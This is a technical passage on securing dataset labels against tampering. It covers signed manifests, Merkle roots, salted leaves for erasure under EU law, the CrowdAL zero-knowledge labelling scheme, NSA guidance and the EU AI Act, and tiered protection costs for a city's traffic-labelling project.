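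Next, the city merges "truck" and "bus" into "heavy vehicle". The aggregation script translates the votes, and the city signs an attestation for the new run. The annotators' records should stay unchanged, because editing them would invalidate their signatures. The script has to translate the votes before counting them. If three annotators chose "truck", "bus" and "car", the original vote was a three-way split, but after translation "heavy vehicle" wins by two to one. Translating only the final labels would miss this. Splitting a class is harder, because a script can't recover a distinction that the annotators never recorded.

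Reviewers then correct 2,000 other labels by signing records that supersede the old ones. Finally, an engineer converts the final labels from CSV to Parquet and repacks the 1,000 shards into 250 larger files.

| Change | Annotators' signatures | Merkle root of the final labels | Shard digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Valid, but for the old instructions | Changes if any label does | Change wherever a label does |
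| Two classes merged | Valid | Changes | All change |
| 2,000 labels corrected | Valid | Changes | About 865 of 1,000 change |
| CSV converted to Parquet | Valid | Same | All change |
| Shards repacked | Valid | Same | None of the old ones match |

The 2,000 corrections change only 0.2% of the labels but invalidate 86% of the shard digests, because they are scattered across the shards. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is $0.999^{2000}\approx 13.5\%$. In the Merkle tree, 998,000 of the million leaves stay the same.

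The root stays the same after conversion and repacking only if each leaf hashes the canonical record, the tree sorts records by clip identifier, and no leaf contains a file name or row number. If the leaves contained row numbers, deleting the fifth clip would change almost every leaf after it. Similarly, the annotators' signatures can be verified only if the platform keeps every signed value exactly as it was.

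An old manifest still describes the old files accurately after any of these changes, and its signature remains valid, but the new version needs its own manifest. The NSA recommends storing every lasting change to a data element as a new entry with a description of the change, so the earlier version remains available for comparison.

### Why teams switch checks off

A training job that checks only shard digests would stop after each of those changes. If the city exports its labels weekly, causing about 50 harmless mismatches a year, and is attacked once in ten years, only about one alarm in 500 is real. Engineers who have come to expect harmless mismatches will accept the attacker's files too.

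If the database's certificate check fails at the start of a training run, NSA recommends aborting the run and auditing the entire database, so even a false alarm leads to a full audit. This advice is sensible when alarms are rare, but no team will audit 3,000,000 records every week.

A second comparison can remove most of the false alarms. When a shard digest changes, a program computes one Merkle root from the labels in the old files and another from the labels in the new files. If the roots match, no final label has changed, and the program can accept the new files as long as an authorised engineer signed the conversion. If the roots differ, the program lists the changed labels and checks them against the reviewers' signed corrections. For example, if 2,048 labels changed but reviewers signed only 2,000 corrections, someone has to explain the 48 changes without a signed correction.

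This works only if the city keeps the old files or their leaf digests. A team that overwrites its labels at every export can see that something changed but can't find out what.

### Privacy and the right to erasure

Signed records can also reveal a lot about the person who signs them. If each of annotator 17's 500 daily records includes the time to the second, anyone who has them can work out when the annotator takes breaks, how quickly they work and which days they were ill. If the annotator instead signs one batch at the end of each day, the records show only which days they worked. The city can keep the exact times in a private database for as long as it needs them to check for shared accounts or implausibly fast work.

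The register can list a public key under a label such as "annotator-17" instead of a name, while a separate file, open to very few people, links the label to a person. Using a new key for each project also keeps outsiders from connecting one person's work across datasets. Under EU law, however, such *pseudonymous* data count as personal data as long as someone can link them to the person.

Under the same law, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data. This conflicts with a log designed so that nobody can remove an entry. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines advising organisations to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so would prevent them from meeting their data protection duties. Under the draft, hashing alone doesn't make the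 data anonymous.

A plain digest indeed hides very little. With 300 possible annotators and six labels, an outsider who knows the clip and the guidelines has only 1,800 possible records to try. As with its secret test labels, the city should therefore add a 32-byte random value $r$, called a *salt*, to each leaf:

$$\text{leaf}=H(0\,\|\,r\,\|\,R)$$

To erase record $R$, the city deletes $R$ and $r$ but leaves the leaf's digest in the tree. The root doesn't change, and the inclusion proofs of all other records still work.

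The city must also delete the annotator's signature if it stored one outside $R$. Otherwise an outsider could recover the record despite the salt by testing that signature against every public key and every possible label.

Deleting a whole record means that nobody can recount the vote for that clip. A leaf with two separately salted parts avoids this:

$$\text{leaf}=H\big(0\,\|\,H(r_1\,\|\,\text{judgement})\,\|\,H(r_2\,\|\,\text{annotator, signature})\big)$$

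The city can then delete the second part and keep the first, so that a verifier can still count the votes. The verifier can no longer check who cast this vote, and has to trust an earlier signed statement from the platform that the annotator's signature was valid. The city also can no longer find all of that person's labels if they later turn out to be false. It therefore has to decide how long it needs the link between the annotator and the labels, and whether the law allows it to keep the link that long.

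Hou, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *CrowdAL*, try to hide the link from the start. Their system uses active learning, in which the model chooses the items it would learn most from and sends those to people for labelling. Workers submit labels through smart contracts on a blockchain, with zero-knowledge proofs in place of names:

1. A worker who joins a job publishes a commitment to a secret value.
2. When submitting a label, the worker proves knowledge of the secret behind one of the published commitments without revealing which one. The label can come from any blockchain address.
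3. Submitting a label uses up the joining commitment, which prevents the worker from using it twice, and creates a new single-use commitment for the label.
4. When the job ends, the worker proves how many of their labels match the published answers without showing which labels were theirs.

The payment then depends on that score, so the city could pay annotator 17 for accurate work without keeping a list of their label for each clip. But the city could not withdraw all of annotator 17's labels after a theft, because nobody could find them.

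The scoring rule is a separate weakness. Hou and colleagues score workers against the predictions of a model trained on the workers' own majority votes. If most workers mistake buses for trucks, the model may learn the same mistake, and a worker who labeled the buses correctly may earn less.

*CrowdAL* is a short poster based on a master's thesis, and its only experiment measured transaction fees on a local copy of the Ethereum blockchain. The contracts with zero-knowledge proofs cost more than the others. Hou and colleagues didn't report how long a worker's computer takes to make a proof, or test whether the timing of submissions could identify workers. Even without timing information, an observer of a job with three workers has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

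### Official advice and legal duties

The joint guidance that the NSA published in May 2025 is the most specific official advice on the subject. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The law doesn't require organisations to follow its recommendations, but a customer can make them binding by writing them into a contract.

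The EU AI Act imposes duties only on certain systems, and in general terms. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring and in some medical devices. Providers must have suitable practices for annotation and labelling, and their datasets must be as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attacks, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

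| Measure | NSA's guidance | Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes of datasets | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Quantum-resistant signatures, including on RLHF data | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Signed, append-only provenance database | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Sound labelling practices | Recommended | Required |
| Measures against data poisoning | Recommended | Required where appropriate |

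The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The city's model would probably not be high-risk if it only produced traffic statistics, but it might be if it served as a safety component in managing road traffic.

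A provider could use signed manifests as evidence that it had taken measures against poisoning, but they wouldn't be enough for Article 10, because a signed dataset can still be full of errors.

NSA recommends a signed, append-only provenance database to help ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". If the city runs the database alone, outside witnesses are also needed, because the city could otherwise rewrite the history and sign it again. NSA also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing they know to be compromised, but a supplier can truthfully certify this without having checked the data.

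### Incidents at annotation vendors

Most known security failures at annotation companies involve exposed data. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept documents about its clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce and grade training data, suffered a data breach in 2026. Neither is a documented case of altered labels. Hashes and signatures wouldn't have prevented either one, because they don't stop anyone from reading a file.

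Exposure can still lead to tampering. A leaked password may let an attacker edit records, and a leaked list of known-answer items lets a careless annotator pass every test. If outsiders can also edit the guidelines, honest annotators will follow false instructions. The guideline digest in each record would at least identify the labels made under the altered version.

As an example of deliberate insider sabotage, Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who interfered with internal models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. That case involved models rather than labels and happened at the developer rather than a vendor.

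The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that label tampering is rare, because a company that never recorded a digest would be unlikely to notice an edited label.

### Three levels of protection

The city can add protection in stages. The storage figures below cover the manifest and its signatures, with ML-DSA-65 for the manifest and Ed25519 for daily batches. The staff times are rough estimates.

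| Level | Storage | Staff time | Attacks it stops | Attacks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Signed files*: a signed manifest with a version number and expiry time, checked before every run | 0.1 MB | A few days | Edited, missing or extra shards, and outdated versions | Changes made before the city signs |
| *Signed records*: also daily batches signed by the platform, a signed task list and a repeatable vote | 0.5 MB | Several weeks | Records edited or deleted after the platform signs them, and a falsified vote | Forgery by platform staff or with a stolen password |
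| *Signed by annotators*: also a key for each annotator, trusted timestamps and a log with witnesses | 0.9 MB | 100 hours for enrolment, plus continuing support | Forgery by platform staff who lack the annotators' keys, backdated records and conflicting versions | Dishonest or mistaken annotators, and a page that plays the wrong clip |

Dahme ranks hashes, signed manifests and append-only storage highest for return on investment, but gives no costs. The estimates support that ranking for the manifest, which takes a few days and stops anyone who can write only to the storage folder. The third level makes sense mainly when the city has reason to distrust the platform or expects a dispute over who made a label. A small team that labels its own data on its own server would gain little from it, because the same few people would control the keys, the platform and the register.
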